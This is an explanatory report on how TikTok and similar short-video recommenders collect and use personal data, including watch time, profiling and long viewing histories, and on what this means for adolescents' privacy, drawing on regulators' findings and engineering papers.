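# How short-video recommendation depends on personal data, and what it means for adolescent privacy

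## What is a short-video feed, and what does the platform record?

A short-video feed is an endless stream of brief clips that fill a phone's screen one at a time. The viewer swipes to move to the next clip. TikTok is the best-known app with such a feed, and its videos typically run for 30 to 50 seconds. Instagram's Reels and YouTube's Shorts work similarly. These services choose each clip with a recommender system, which is software that predicts how a user will respond to each available item and shows the items that score highest. The predictions depend on records of what the user did before. When a teenager spends an hour or two a day in the app, the company that runs it accumulates a detailed account of what holds her attention.

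TikTok began as the foreign counterpart of Douyin, a Chinese app. ByteDance, a Beijing technology company, launched Douyin in 2016 with an algorithm it had refined in its news business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China’s Digital Platforms* (2026). A year later, ByteDance bought musical.ly, a short-video app with 80 million monthly users in the United States, and used that audience to launch TikTok there. About 82 million Americans now open TikTok every day.

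Adolescents, meaning users aged 13 to 17, are a large part of the audience. In a January 2026 post, *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture*, the market research company Forrester reports that 67% of online 12- to 17-year-olds in the United States say they use TikTok every week. *Recommended Content in TikTok*, a risk assessment by the American children's media charity Common Sense Media, cites a 2023 study of more than 400,000 families. In that study, children aged 4 to 18 averaged 112 minutes a day on TikTok in the United States and 120 minutes worldwide. Because this age range is wider, the average for 13- to 17-year-olds alone could be higher or lower.

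### How it differs from a feed of friends' posts

On the older kind of social network, users chose friends or accounts to follow, and the feed showed what those people posted, so the number of new posts each day was limited. TikTok still offers "Following" and "Friends" feeds based on such lists, but its default screen, the For You feed, does not need one. The platform fills it with videos from people the user may never have heard of, and the feed does not run out. Common Sense Media repeats an estimate from a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that recommendations supply 90 to 95% of what TikTok users see. Instagram put the share of recommended content on its own platform at 50% in 2024.

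The layout matters as much as the source of the videos. YouTube's home page shows a set of titles and pictures, and the viewer picks one. If there are twelve on the screen, eleven can be bad guesses without doing much harm. The For You feed shows one video, which starts without a tap, and the viewer doesn't know what comes next. The platform makes the choice that the viewer makes on YouTube, so it needs a prediction for every swipe. At 30 to 50 seconds a video, 112 minutes a day is roughly 134 to 224 videos if the viewer watches each one to the end. Someone who skips a lot will get through many more.

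The same layout produces the data for the next prediction. Because only one clip is on the screen, a swipe after three seconds is a reaction to that clip alone.

### Signals, profiles and inferences

Personal data is any information linked to an identifiable person or account. Examples include a phone number and a record that a particular account stayed on a clip about acne for 32 seconds on a Tuesday night.

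Some personal data records a preference that the user meant to express. Likes, follows and taps on "not interested" are explicit signals of this kind. An implicit signal is behaviour that the platform treats as a sign of preference although the user did not mean it as one, such as watching a video to the end. The main implicit signal on short-video platforms is watch time, which is how long a user stays on a video. Hales and Hawkins (2026), in *Personalization and Youth Online*, a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, make the same distinction for digital services generally. A student who selects her preferred subjects on a learning site gets explicit personalisation, while a teenager whose streaming service tracks which videos he finishes gets implicit personalisation.

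Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's interests, traits or behaviour. A platform that marks an account as likely to respond to skin-care videos has profiled the account's owner. Profiling produces inferred data, which means facts or guesses about a person that the platform derives and the person never supplied. For example, an estimated age group is inferred data about that person even when the estimate is wrong.

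### The nine categories of data

The fullest public inventory of what TikTok collects comes from a Canadian investigation. One federal and three provincial privacy regulators opened it in February 2023 and reported in September 2025. TikTok gave them a 31-page table of data elements. Their published report, *Joint investigation of TikTok Pte. Ltd* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025), summarises the data used for personalising content and targeting adverts in nine categories.

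| Category | What it can include | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Email address, phone number, name, age, gender | The user supplies it |
| Posted content | Videos, images, comments, hashtags and their metadata | The user supplies most of it |
| Image and audio analysis | Results from software that examines the pictures and sound in videos, for instance to detect a face | The platform derives it |
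| Engagement | Viewing behaviour, likes, shares, comments, searches, browsing history, signs of interest or lack of interest | The platform observes it |
| Purchases | Transaction history | The platform observes it |
| Device | IP address, mobile carrier, operating system, network, advertising identifiers, system settings | The platform observes it |
| Contacts | The phone's contact list, Facebook friends, friends on TikTok, mutual connections | The user supplies some; other users supply some; the platform derives the rest |
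| Approximate location | Position to within about three square kilometres | The platform observes or estimates it |
| Outside partners | Reports from advertisers and from companies that measure advertising | Third parties supply it |

TikTok did not sort its list by where the data comes from, and the sources are not always easy to separate. The engagement category includes both likes, which users give on purpose, and watch time, which the app records as they watch. Data about a user can also come from other people. TikTok can suggest an account to someone whose contact list includes the account owner's details, so a teenager who never shared her own contacts can still appear in the data through a classmate who did.

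The partner category covers what people do outside the app. An advertiser can put a piece of TikTok's code, called the Pixel, on its own website to help find out whether its campaign worked. The code sends TikTok data about what visitors do there, such as shopping.

The location data TikTok collects varies by country, and the three-square-kilometre figure is for Canada. When TikTok's American business changed hands in January 2026, users there had to accept new terms covering "new types of location information", according to AFP's *TikTok in the US goes American, but questions remain* (2026).

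Users don't normally generate all nine categories of data at once. Collection depends on the user's activity, device and account settings, according to the *Report of findings* from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, the version of the findings with full notes. For example, someone who never posts generates almost no data in the second category, and most users post no videos.

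The inventory is also based on TikTok's own account. The investigators interviewed employees in front of a court reporter, watched demonstrations at the Toronto office and tried the app themselves, but they don't list inspecting raw logs among their methods. TikTok disagreed with most of their findings and denies that its analysis of faces and voices amounts to biometrics. A company has little reason to exaggerate its data collection to a privacy regulator, so the nine categories are better read as a minimum.

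### What the company does with it

TikTok gave the Canadian regulators seven uses for this data:

1. estimating a user's interests, location, age range, gender and spending power;
2. recommending videos;
3. delivering targeted advertising and marketing;
4. training, testing and developing its algorithms and machine-learning tools;
5. measuring advertising campaigns and improving the advertising models;
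6. keeping the platform safe, for instance by removing inappropriate content;
7. complying with the law.

The fourth, training, means adjusting a model by feeding it many past examples, here of what people watched and how they reacted. Records of a teenager's evening on the app can therefore affect other people's feeds as well as her own, because they can go into the model that scores videos for all users. TikTok's privacy policy mentioned training, but the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia and its partners found the wording too vague for a reader to learn which models the company trained or with what data.

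TikTok described recommendation as a way to personalise the platform and improve the user's experience, while the regulators said it promotes engagement and increases "dwell time", the time people spend watching or otherwise using the app. Both descriptions can be true. Hales and Hawkins compare a children's learning site, which may track the lessons a pupil completes in order to offer the next suitable exercise, with a social platform, which may track scrolls and pauses to keep people on it longer. Both may collect data in the same way, but their purposes and risks differ.

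Advertising funds TikTok, which is free to use. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners describe delivering adverts as TikTok's core commercial business. Longer visits allow the company to show more adverts and collect more viewing records, which it can use to choose both the videos and the adverts.

### Who controls the data and the algorithm

Since January 2026, TikTok has had a separate company for the United States, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture. It was formed because a 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the country or face a ban. According to its founding press release, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the joint venture protects American users' data in a cloud run by Oracle, the American software company, makes the decisions on content moderation, and retrains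 the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Three managing investors, Silver Lake, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, hold 15% each. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law would count the company as under foreign control.

Besides its shares, ByteDance has kept the intellectual property in the algorithm, and the joint venture is to license a copy, as the Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026. TikTok's global business also kept advertising, e-commerce and marketing in the United States. For an American teenager, one company therefore holds the viewing records and chooses the videos, and another runs the advertising business. The press release does not specify which records pass between them. Gordon (2026) observed in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement looks a lot like a plan ByteDance proposed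 years ago.

It is hard to judge from outside how independent the venture is in practice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concludes that the venture functions independently and that ByteDance's staff and systems cannot directly reach the protected data, relying for these facts on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. In May 2026, Senator Markey (2026) wrote to the venture's president that it had disclosed little about the safeguards on its algorithm.

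ByteDance still controls TikTok outside the United States. In Canada, the responsible company is TikTok Pte. Ltd. of Singapore, which is owned by TikTok Ltd., which is owned by ByteDance Ltd. Employees of affiliated companies, including some in China, can access users' personal data in certain circumstances. TikTok told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that staff in China must first get approval through a process overseen by people outside China.

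### One minute of viewing

The log below shows an invented 15-year-old watching invented clips, and its layout is not TikTok's, but the types of entry are realistic. TikTok's privacy summary for teenagers, published in June 2025, mentions details of the videos and adverts that users watch and the time they spend on the app. The Canadian regulators count searches, browsing habits, view time, comments and likes as engagement.

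| Time | What happens | What the platform can record | Type of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:14:00 | She opens the app | Start of session, device, network, approximate location | Device and location |
| 21:14:01 | A 34-second football clip starts | Clip shown, first in session | Exposure |
| 21:14:04 | She swipes it away | Watch time 3 seconds out of 34 | Implicit signal |
| 21:14:04 | A 16-second clip about acne starts | Clip shown, second in session | Exposure |
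| 21:14:20 | The clip ends and she lets it play again | Full view, repeat view begun | Implicit signal |
| 21:14:25 | She opens the comments and writes nothing | Comments opened | Implicit signal |
| 21:14:36 | She swipes on | Watch time 32 seconds on a 16-second clip | Implicit signal |
| 21:14:36 | A 20-second advert for a mobile game starts | Advert shown | Exposure |
| 21:14:41 | She swipes it away | Watch time 5 seconds out of 20 | Implicit signal |
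| 21:14:41 | A 45-second algebra lesson starts | Clip shown, fourth in session | Exposure |
| 21:14:52 | She taps the heart | Like, 11 seconds into the clip | Explicit signal |
| 21:15:00 | The lesson is still playing | Watch time 19 seconds so far | Implicit signal |

In that minute, she told the platform only that she liked an algebra lesson. She watched the acne clip longest, for 32 seconds, and from that the platform could infer an interest in skin care that she never stated.

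## How does the feed turn viewing into the next recommendation?

A short-video platform holds too many clips to assess them all at every swipe, so its recommender works in stages. Fast software pulls a shortlist from the library, and a slower, more accurate model predicts how the viewer would respond to each clip. The platform then combines the predictions into a score, applies some checks and shows the top-ranked clip. TikTok's *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* lists the steps as selecting videos, predicting, ranking, a similarity check and recommendation rules.

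TikTok describes these steps publicly in general terms. Most of the engineering detail comes from papers by ByteDance staff about Douyin and by staff of Kuaishou, a rival Chinese app. These details may differ from what TikTok runs today, because ByteDance's engineers ran their experiments with long viewing histories on Douyin, and the American joint venture is retraining its copy of the algorithm. The engineers do sometimes write "Douyin / TikTok", as if the task were the same on both.

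### Turning videos and people into numbers

The recommender first represents each video as a list of numbers that software can do arithmetic on, called an embedding. Training adjusts the numbers until videos that appeal to the same people have similar lists. The individual numbers rarely have a meaning a person could name. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset from the Russian social network VK, gives 64 numbers for each video.

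A toy version needs only two. Suppose the first number happens to track skin care and the second sport. An acne clip might have the embedding (0.9, 0.0) and a football clip (0.1, 0.9). The 15-year-old in the log above, who let the acne clip replay and swiped the football away, might have (0.8, 0.1). To measure the match, the software multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results:

- acne: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.72
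- football: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17

Another acne clip is therefore the better match.

The numbers that represent a viewer, her embedding, come from her past activity. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (Dzhoha, Mirylenka et al., 2025) describes a simple method used for a video feed in the shopping app of the online retailer Zalando. The method averages the embeddings of the products a customer recently viewed or bought, and each product's weight shrinks exponentially with the time since that interaction. If the weight halved every day, for instance, a product viewed a week ago would count less than 1% as much as one viewed today.

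Douyin's models keep the individual actions separate for longer. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a user's history as a long series of pairs, each containing a video and what the user did with it. Each pair gets its own embedding, so the model represents a skipped football clip differently from the same clip watched to the end.

### Finding the shortlist

The first stage has to use little computation. Douyin uses a "two-tower" model for it, according to the technology outlet Pandaily. One neural network produces the user's embedding and another produces the videos', and the system looks for videos whose embeddings match the user's. Because a video's embedding doesn't depend on who is watching, the platform can compute it in advance. When a request arrives, the system needs only the user's embedding and a fast search.

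TikTok searches only videos that have passed its initial moderation, and it describes the shortlist only as "a large number" of videos. On Douyin, a rough ranking and some filtering shorten the list further before the most accurate model runs.

### Predicting what the viewer will do

For each remaining clip, TikTok predicts several responses. Its examples include the chance that the user will like, share, comment on, finish or skip the video, follow its author, tap the soundtrack or mark the video as "not interested", and how long she will watch. The inputs include her region, her device's language setting and operating system, the accounts she follows and her recent interactions, as well as the video's length, hashtags, soundtrack and time of posting.

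The software can recommend acne videos without any understanding of acne. Douyin's transparency website describes its algorithms as finding correlations between behaviour and features of the content "rather than understanding the content itself", according to Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*.

Guan and colleagues explain how Douyin predicts one of these responses, the chance that a user will finish a clip. The model compares the candidate with every item in her history and gives each item a match score. It then converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1, using the formula

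weight of item *i* = exp(score *i*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the whole history.

Suppose the candidate is a clip about acne cream and the history has three items: an acne clip she replayed, with a match score of 2; a make-up lesson she finished, with a score of 1; and a football clip she skipped, with a score of 0. These scores give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model adds up the three items' embeddings in those proportions, repeats the comparison in several layers, and combines the result with other information about the user and the video to produce a probability. If the candidate were a football clip, the skipped football clip would get more weight, so the same history can lead to a different prediction for each candidate.

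### Adding the predictions up

The platform then combines each clip's predictions into one number to sort by. Douyin has published a simplified rule that multiplies the predicted probability of an action by the value the company gives that action. The value can be positive or negative, according to Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, a repost of Douyin's own explanation. A high predicted chance of a dislike can therefore lower a clip's rank.

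The weights in the following example are invented. A like is worth 5 points, a comment 10 and each expected second of viewing 0.2.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 4% × 5 = 0.20 | 10% × 5 = 0.50 |
| Comment | 0.5% × 10 = 0.05 | 1% × 10 = 0.10 |
| Viewing time | 20 seconds × 0.2 = 4.00 | 9 seconds × 0.2 = 1.80 |
| **Score** | **4.25** | **2.40** |

The platform shows video A, although the viewer is more than twice as likely to like video B. Almost all of A's score comes from viewing time. If each second of viewing were worth less than about 0.03 points, the platform would show B instead. A company can therefore change what its users see by altering one weight, without collecting any new data about them.

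A similar formula from TikTok became public in 2021. The New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, reported on an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". A TikTok spokeswoman confirmed that it was authentic and said the company had written it for nontechnical employees, according to the passage of his column quoted on the blog Pixel Envy. Gizmodo Australia reprinted the equation:

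P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The published equation came without definitions. Outsiders took P to mean a predicted probability, E an expected amount and V the value that TikTok puts on the action. Douyin's explanation supports that reading, because it also multiplies a probability by a value. TikTok has not published the values, and the document describes the equation as "highly simplified". The equation includes only the viewer's actions, but the document lists "creator value" and "platform value" among the algorithm's four goals, so the real formula may well have had other terms. TikTok may also have changed it since. Researchers have to run test accounts and watch how the feed changes to find out how much a like or a pause counts.

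Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, reviewed the leaked document and called the engine it described "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". As quoted by FlowingData (2021), he attributed TikTok's advantage to huge volumes of data and highly engaged users who accept what an algorithm picks for them. He was an outsider judging a short document, and ByteDance's models have changed a good deal since. The later papers support him on the importance of data, because much of the engineering they describe is meant to make longer histories usable.

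### Why seconds watched can mislead

In the example, viewing time decided the result. Suppose that video A lasts 60 seconds and video B lasts 10. The viewer would then have watched a third of A and nearly all of B, so her longer viewing time for A would be weak evidence that she prefers it.

Long videos collect more seconds whether or not people enjoy them, so a model trained on raw watch time recommends too many of them (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*). Dividing the time watched by the video's length favours short videos instead, because a 10-second clip is easy to finish. Zalando's first personalised feed, for example, counted a video as relevant if the viewer watched more than half of it, and it favoured short videos so strongly that the company didn't adopt the model.

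Liu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, replace the number of seconds watched with two percentiles. The first ranks the view against everyone else's views of the same video. The second ranks it against the same user's views of other videos of similar length, using groups of videos sorted by duration (four groups, for instance). A percentile of 70 means that the view lasted at least as long as 70% of the views in the comparison.

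These figures, again invented, show how it might work for someone who really did watch A for 20 seconds and B for 9:

| | Video A, 20 of 60 seconds | Video B, 9 of 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with other viewers of this video | 30th percentile | 70th percentile |
| Compared with her own views of similar-length videos | 35th percentile | 75th percentile |
| Combined | 26th percentile | 80th percentile |

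The method combines the two percentiles by converting each to a position on a bell curve, adding the positions, dividing by the square root of 2 and converting the result back to a percentile. When both percentiles are low, the combined figure is lower than either, because two low results are stronger evidence than one. Video B is now the much stronger sign of interest, although she watched it for less than half as long. The company can then train its model to predict these corrected figures instead of raw seconds.

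In a live test on a large short-video platform, the combined method raised watch time by 0.32% and cut the skip rate by 0.86% compared with the model then in use. The changes are small, but they show that the correction helped in practice as well as on past data.

The correction also increases the need for personal data. The platform can compare a view with other people's views of the same video without knowing much about the viewer, but to compare it with her own habits, it needs many of her earlier views in each length group. In a public dataset from Kuaishou, Liu and colleagues found that nobody in the tenth of users with the fewest records had more than ten views. Ten views spread over four length groups leaves two or three in each, which is too few for a useful percentile. For part of their analysis, they therefore sorted users into ten clusters and compared each person with their cluster.

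In the live test, the comparison with the user's own habits raised watch time by 0.25% when used alone, while the comparison with other viewers raised it by only 0.06%. However, the comparison with other viewers increased the number of videos watched by more.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model to represent the typical viewing pattern of each user or group as an embedding, so the live system does not need to look up old viewing logs. This saves storage and time when the platform chooses a video. Training still requires the logs, however, and an embedding of how long one person usually watches is itself data about that person.

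Google has tried another correction on YouTube Shorts, described in *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026). The method first predicts a viewer's response from the video's length, the circumstances of the session and how readily that person tends to react in general. It then treats only behaviour beyond this baseline as evidence of enjoyment, so a like from someone who rarely likes anything counts for more than one from someone who likes nearly everything. This method also relies on a record of each person's habits. The baseline alone predicted likes with an accuracy of 0.19 (higher is better) and the other part of the model alone managed 0.07, but together they reached 0.32. In a 14-day live test, the method raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

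### Checks for variety and safety

The highest-scoring clips may be too similar, so TikTok replaces some of them if, for example, they use the same sound. The feed must also include creators from the user's region, and videos made by users under 16 can't appear in anyone's For You feed. TikTok also limits "overtly mature content" to adults. To apply these age rules, the platform needs an age for every account, so the safety checks also use personal data.

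Douyin has put an interactive demonstration of its algorithm online. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, visitors can move a slider to add random variation and watch a uniform list of recommendations become more mixed. They can also turn a clock to see how the time of day affects which videos are recommended. The demonstration uses a virtual user and doesn't show how much variation Douyin adds for real users.

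Recommending more varied videos may reduce viewing time. In *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) gave 30 university students in South Korea a test app with 1,000 popular short videos. After each video, the students saw recommendations either from the same category or from a mix of five. Every student used both versions, for two days each. The median time on one video was 45 seconds with same-category recommendations and 34 seconds with the mix, and the median total per session was 1,079 seconds and 700 seconds, respectively. The sample was small, and the students clicked on the next video instead of swiping to it, so the size of the effect on TikTok could be quite different. Kim and Lee built their app partly because researchers outside the companies can rarely run such experiments.

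Variety and viewing time don't always conflict. When Guan and colleagues gave Douyin's model longer histories, users spent more time in the app, and the number of content categories per user rose by 1.6%. A longer history may contain more interests to draw on than the last few hours do.

### How one view changes the next choice

After the swipe, the platform can use the new record of the view in two ways. First, the record joins the user's history, which the model uses when it next ranks videos for her. Second, it becomes a training example. Suppose the model had estimated an 80% chance that she would finish the clip. The standard formula gives the model a penalty of 0.22 if she finishes it and 1.61 if she swipes away. Training adjusts the model's numbers to reduce such penalties across a very large number of views.

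How quickly viewing changes the recommendations depends on the system. In 2022, ByteDance engineers described Monolith, a recommender that trained on new actions as they came in and copied the updated embeddings to the live service within minutes. It also kept a separate embedding for each user and each video, whereas many systems save memory by having several share one. ByteDance's more recent papers concentrate on how much of a person's history the model can take into account.

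The 2025 version of Douyin's system uses up to 10,000 past interactions per user. Many earlier models compared every item in the history with every other, which requires far more computation as the history grows. Guan and colleagues compare each item only with the candidate video. For a history of 10,000, this takes less than a tenth of the computation of the older method. They also reduce computation by training mostly on shorter histories, of about 2,000 interactions on average. Training on a user's most recent interactions improved the predictions, while training on a random sample of the same history did not.

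A year later, *SequenceO1* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the limit to 100,000 interactions, and the system now serves all of Douyin's traffic. According to the paper, a single year of viewing can easily produce a history roughly that long. The American figures in the previous section are consistent with this, since 134 to 224 videos a day comes to between 49,000 and 82,000 a year, not counting the clips people skip.

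Even the less compute-intensive method is too slow to compare every candidate with 100,000 past actions. The 2026 system therefore condenses the long history into a summary of about 1,000 embeddings. Each past action contributes to these embeddings in different proportions, depending on what it resembles. The live system can reuse a summary for up to an hour, and does so for about 60% of requests. The model also processes the newest 10,000 interactions afresh for each request. An evening of acne videos can therefore affect the feed quickly, while an interest from last winter still influences it.

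The platform builds the summary from the user's behaviour alone and applies the same summary to each video it considers recommending. That makes the summary a profile, even if it contains no readable label such as "worried about her skin".

### One model in place of several stages

Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the separate stages of retrieval and ranking with a single generative model. It predicts recommendations piece by piece from what the user has watched and done, somewhat as a chatbot predicts each piece of a sentence from the text so far. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), OneRec can generate a whole list for a session at once, so it chooses videos in relation to each other instead of scoring each one alone.

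The newer systems still learn from viewing records. After the basic training, Kuaishou trains the model further with rewards. In the first version of OneRec, these came from a second model that had learned to estimate users' preferences, while OneRec-V2 takes them directly from users' reactions, according to *Gryphon-v2* (2026). The Gryphon-v2 system is a hybrid that generates candidates and then passes them to a ranking component, so not all the newer systems abandon ranking as a separate task.

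*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live results from Kuaishou. The *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) gives figures for a later version, which handled a quarter of the app's requests. The table lists both versions alongside the two Douyin systems.

| Source | What changed | Reported result in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, 2025 | Douyin: direct use of 10,000 past interactions | Time in app +0.93%; videos finished +3.35% |
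| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Douyin: 100,000 past interactions | Time in app +1.50%; videos finished +2.33% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | Kuaishou: one generative model | Watch time +1.6% |
| *OneRec Technical Report*, 2025 | Kuaishou: later version of the generative model | Time in app +0.54% on Kuaishou, +1.24% on its Lite version |

For someone who watches for 112 minutes a day, a 1.5% increase adds less than two minutes. Across hundreds of millions of users, it adds an enormous amount of viewing, which explains why companies pay for it. ByteDance accepted an estimated 17% increase in running costs when it replaced its previous system with the 10,000-interaction one.

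The Douyin results don't measure the full value of long histories because neither test compared a long history with a short one or with none. In both tests, the older system could already use thousands of past interactions, though it searched or condensed them more crudely. An offline experiment in the 2026 paper comes closer to measuring that value. When the researchers added the 100,000-interaction summary to a model that saw only the latest 512 interactions, a standard measure of how well it predicts finished videos rose by 1.07%. The extra history helped, but the model had already achieved much of that performance with about two days' worth of heavy viewing.

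In the 2025 test, the benefit was largest for the people who use Douyin least. Their time in the app rose by 2.0%, more than double the overall increase. Guan and colleagues suggest that old records are especially useful when there is little recent behaviour. So a teenager's stored history is no less valuable to the platform if they open the app only at weekends.

### What happens with a new account

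A new account has no viewing history, a difficulty engineers call the cold-start problem. According to the company's explanation quoted by Social Media Today, TikTok invites new users to pick categories such as pets or travel, builds a first feed from these, and refines it as they react to an early set of videos. In a later post, TikTok (2023) also describes the interests that new users express as the starting point.

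If the user skips that step, TikTok can still use the region, device language and operating system, which are all on its list of inputs. The Canadian regulators found that TikTok also collects the phone's contact list and reports from advertisers, which could exist before the first video plays. TikTok's introduction doesn't list either as an input to the feed, but TikTok describes the list as incomplete, so any claim that they shape a new user's first videos is an inference.

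Another solution is to give every new user the same starting profile. Zalando gives new customers an embedding based on its most popular products and replaces it as they begin to browse. When the company launched its video feed, nobody had watched anything there yet, so it used people's browsing and shopping records from the rest of the app. The share of video starts in which the viewer got at least halfway was 39% higher than with a feed that just showed the newest videos. Data from one service can therefore solve the cold start in another, provided the same company holds both.

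New videos have a cold start too, because nobody has reacted to them yet. VK ran a public contest on this problem, in which nearly 800 participants had to pick the 100 users most likely to respond to each new clip. With this approach, the platform uses people's profiles to choose a clip's first viewers, then uses those viewers' reactions to recommend it to everyone else.

### Why totals aren't enough

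A platform could in principle keep only totals, such as how many people finished each video, and discard the records of who they were. It would still know which videos were popular, but not which ones appealed to the same people. Suppose an acne clip and an algebra lesson each have 1,000 likes. The lesson would be a good suggestion for the next person who likes the acne clip if the same 1,000 people liked both, but a poor one if two entirely separate groups did, and the totals would be the same either way.

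If another TikTok user has engaged with two of the same videos as you, TikTok's system may predict that you will also engage with a third video from that user's history. To do this, the platform has to know that the other user's three views came from one account, but it doesn't need the person's name.

Poslavsky and colleagues compared two recommendation models on a sample of VK's records. One recommended the most popular clips to everyone. The other, a fairly simple personalized model, learned from which users had watched which clips for more than 10 seconds. They trained both models on earlier weeks and tested them on later ones. The personalized model scored 0.026 and the popularity model 0.002 on a measure that rewards placing the right clips near the top of a list of 20.

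The gap depends on the test. When the researchers mixed the weeks together, so that the models had data from the period they were tested on, popularity did much better, with 0.022 against 0.066. A platform that constantly updates its totals might be closer to that second result. The two were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.57, on a broader measure of how well a model separates clips a user responds to from those she doesn't. Totals are fairly good at separating strong videos from weak ones in general, but much worse at picking the few that suit a particular person. A feed that shows one clip at a time depends mostly on those few. VK's dataset covers users aged 18 to 70, so the advantage could be larger or smaller for teenagers.

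## Why does someone who only watches generate so much data?

Most TikTok users watch but don't post. TikTok told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that 73.5% of its users in Canada post no videos and 59.2% write no comments. The regulators call people who mainly watch "passive users" or "lurkers", including those who occasionally like a video.

The published figures leave out the share of users who neither post nor comment, but the percentages who do each put it between 32.7% (if nobody does both) and 59.2% (if everyone who posts also comments). Of the 14 million people who used TikTok in Canada in November 2024, that is between 4.6 and 8.3 million. A recommender that learned only from posts and comments would have no data on their tastes. The figures cover users of all ages, so the shares among teenagers could be higher or lower.

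### A reaction to every clip

The platform can still learn from people who only watch because it shows one clip at a time, so every view or swipe is a reaction to that clip alone. Engineers would call each clip a labelled example, meaning a case with a known outcome, and the viewer supplies the label just by using the app.

Clicks are much less useful on short-video apps because the videos start by themselves (*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, 2026). But every view produces a watch time, which reflects whether the viewer skipped the video quickly, watched part of it, finished it or replayed it.

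Poslavsky and colleagues released a public dataset from VK with six months of records covering 10 million users, 19.6 million videos and 40.8 billion views. Every view has a watch time, but deliberate reactions are much rarer than views.

| Action | Total | Views per action |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1.17 billion | 35 |
| Opening the comments | 481 million | 85 |
| Share | 263 million | 155 |
| Tap on the creator's profile | 85 million | 480 |
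| Bookmark | 40 million | 1,000 |
| Dislike | 12 million | 3,400 |

These actions occurred on at most about 5% of views. For the rest, watch time is the only reaction in the dataset. The average user had 4,077 views, totaling about 24 hours, and 117 likes. A small group of heavy users raises these averages, so most people had fewer.

Kuaishou's older KuaiRand dataset covers 8 April to 8 May 2022. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,601 of its users, who had watched a mean of 7,417 videos each (about 239 a day) and a median of 4,623 (about 149 a day). These were probably heavier users than most, because the study included only people who had reported a video or asked not to see it recommended, and people who see more videos have more chances to object. Even so, 60% of them objected to fewer than one video in 1,000.

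The best counts for TikTok come from data donation, in which users request their own records and give them to researchers. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, obtained viewing histories from 100 adults, most of them under 25. The average donor saw 332 videos a day, and the average file listed 39,000 different videos. The daily figure is well above the 134 to 224 estimated earlier for someone who watches every clip to the end, as would be expected if donors skip many videos.

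Each entry in such a file contains only a time and a link, but the time of the next entry usually shows how long the person watched. If one clip started at 21:14:04 and the next at 21:14:36, the person watched the first for 32 seconds.

### Does watching alone steer the feed?

These records affect what a user sees only if the platform acts on them. Researchers can check whether it does with a sock-puppet audit, in which they run automated accounts with set traits and record what the platform shows each account. Many audits combine watching with likes, follows or searches, which makes it hard to tell which action changed the feed.

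In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating watching from other activity. They ran TikTok's Android app on simulated phones with new accounts. They skipped the menu of interests, denied access to the contact list, and didn't like videos or follow anyone. For each of three topics, they used one account to search for the topic and watch 25 of the results. On the same account, they then went through 200 clips in the For You feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. On a comparison account, they skipped everything.

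| Topic | Share of feed after watching | Share for the comparison account |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |

These accounts had also searched, so the differences can't all be due to watching. In a separate check without searches, the researchers used one account to watch cooking videos that turned up in its ordinary feed, and recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about the viewing. They altered the messages to look as if they came from four new accounts and sent them to TikTok without playing any videos on those accounts. All four then received considerably more cooking videos than three accounts with no history, and about as many as the original account. The check covered a single topic, but it is strong evidence that a viewing record is enough to personalise a feed.

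Skipping a video also affects what the feed shows. In another test, Kaplan and colleagues gave six accounts the same cooking history. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the two accounts that kept watching it and 16% for the two that skipped it. For the two that marked cooking videos as "not interested", the share fell to 4.75%, close to that of an account with no history. Marking videos this way therefore had a stronger effect than skipping them, as it did in 10 of 15 later runs across the three topics. The other five runs showed no significant difference.

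Watch time has a similar effect on YouTube. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared accounts that watched every video for the same short time with accounts that watched longer when a video matched an assigned interest. It found that small differences in watch time were enough to make later recommendations more relevant to that interest. The study tested only geopolitical topics, such as Russia and China.

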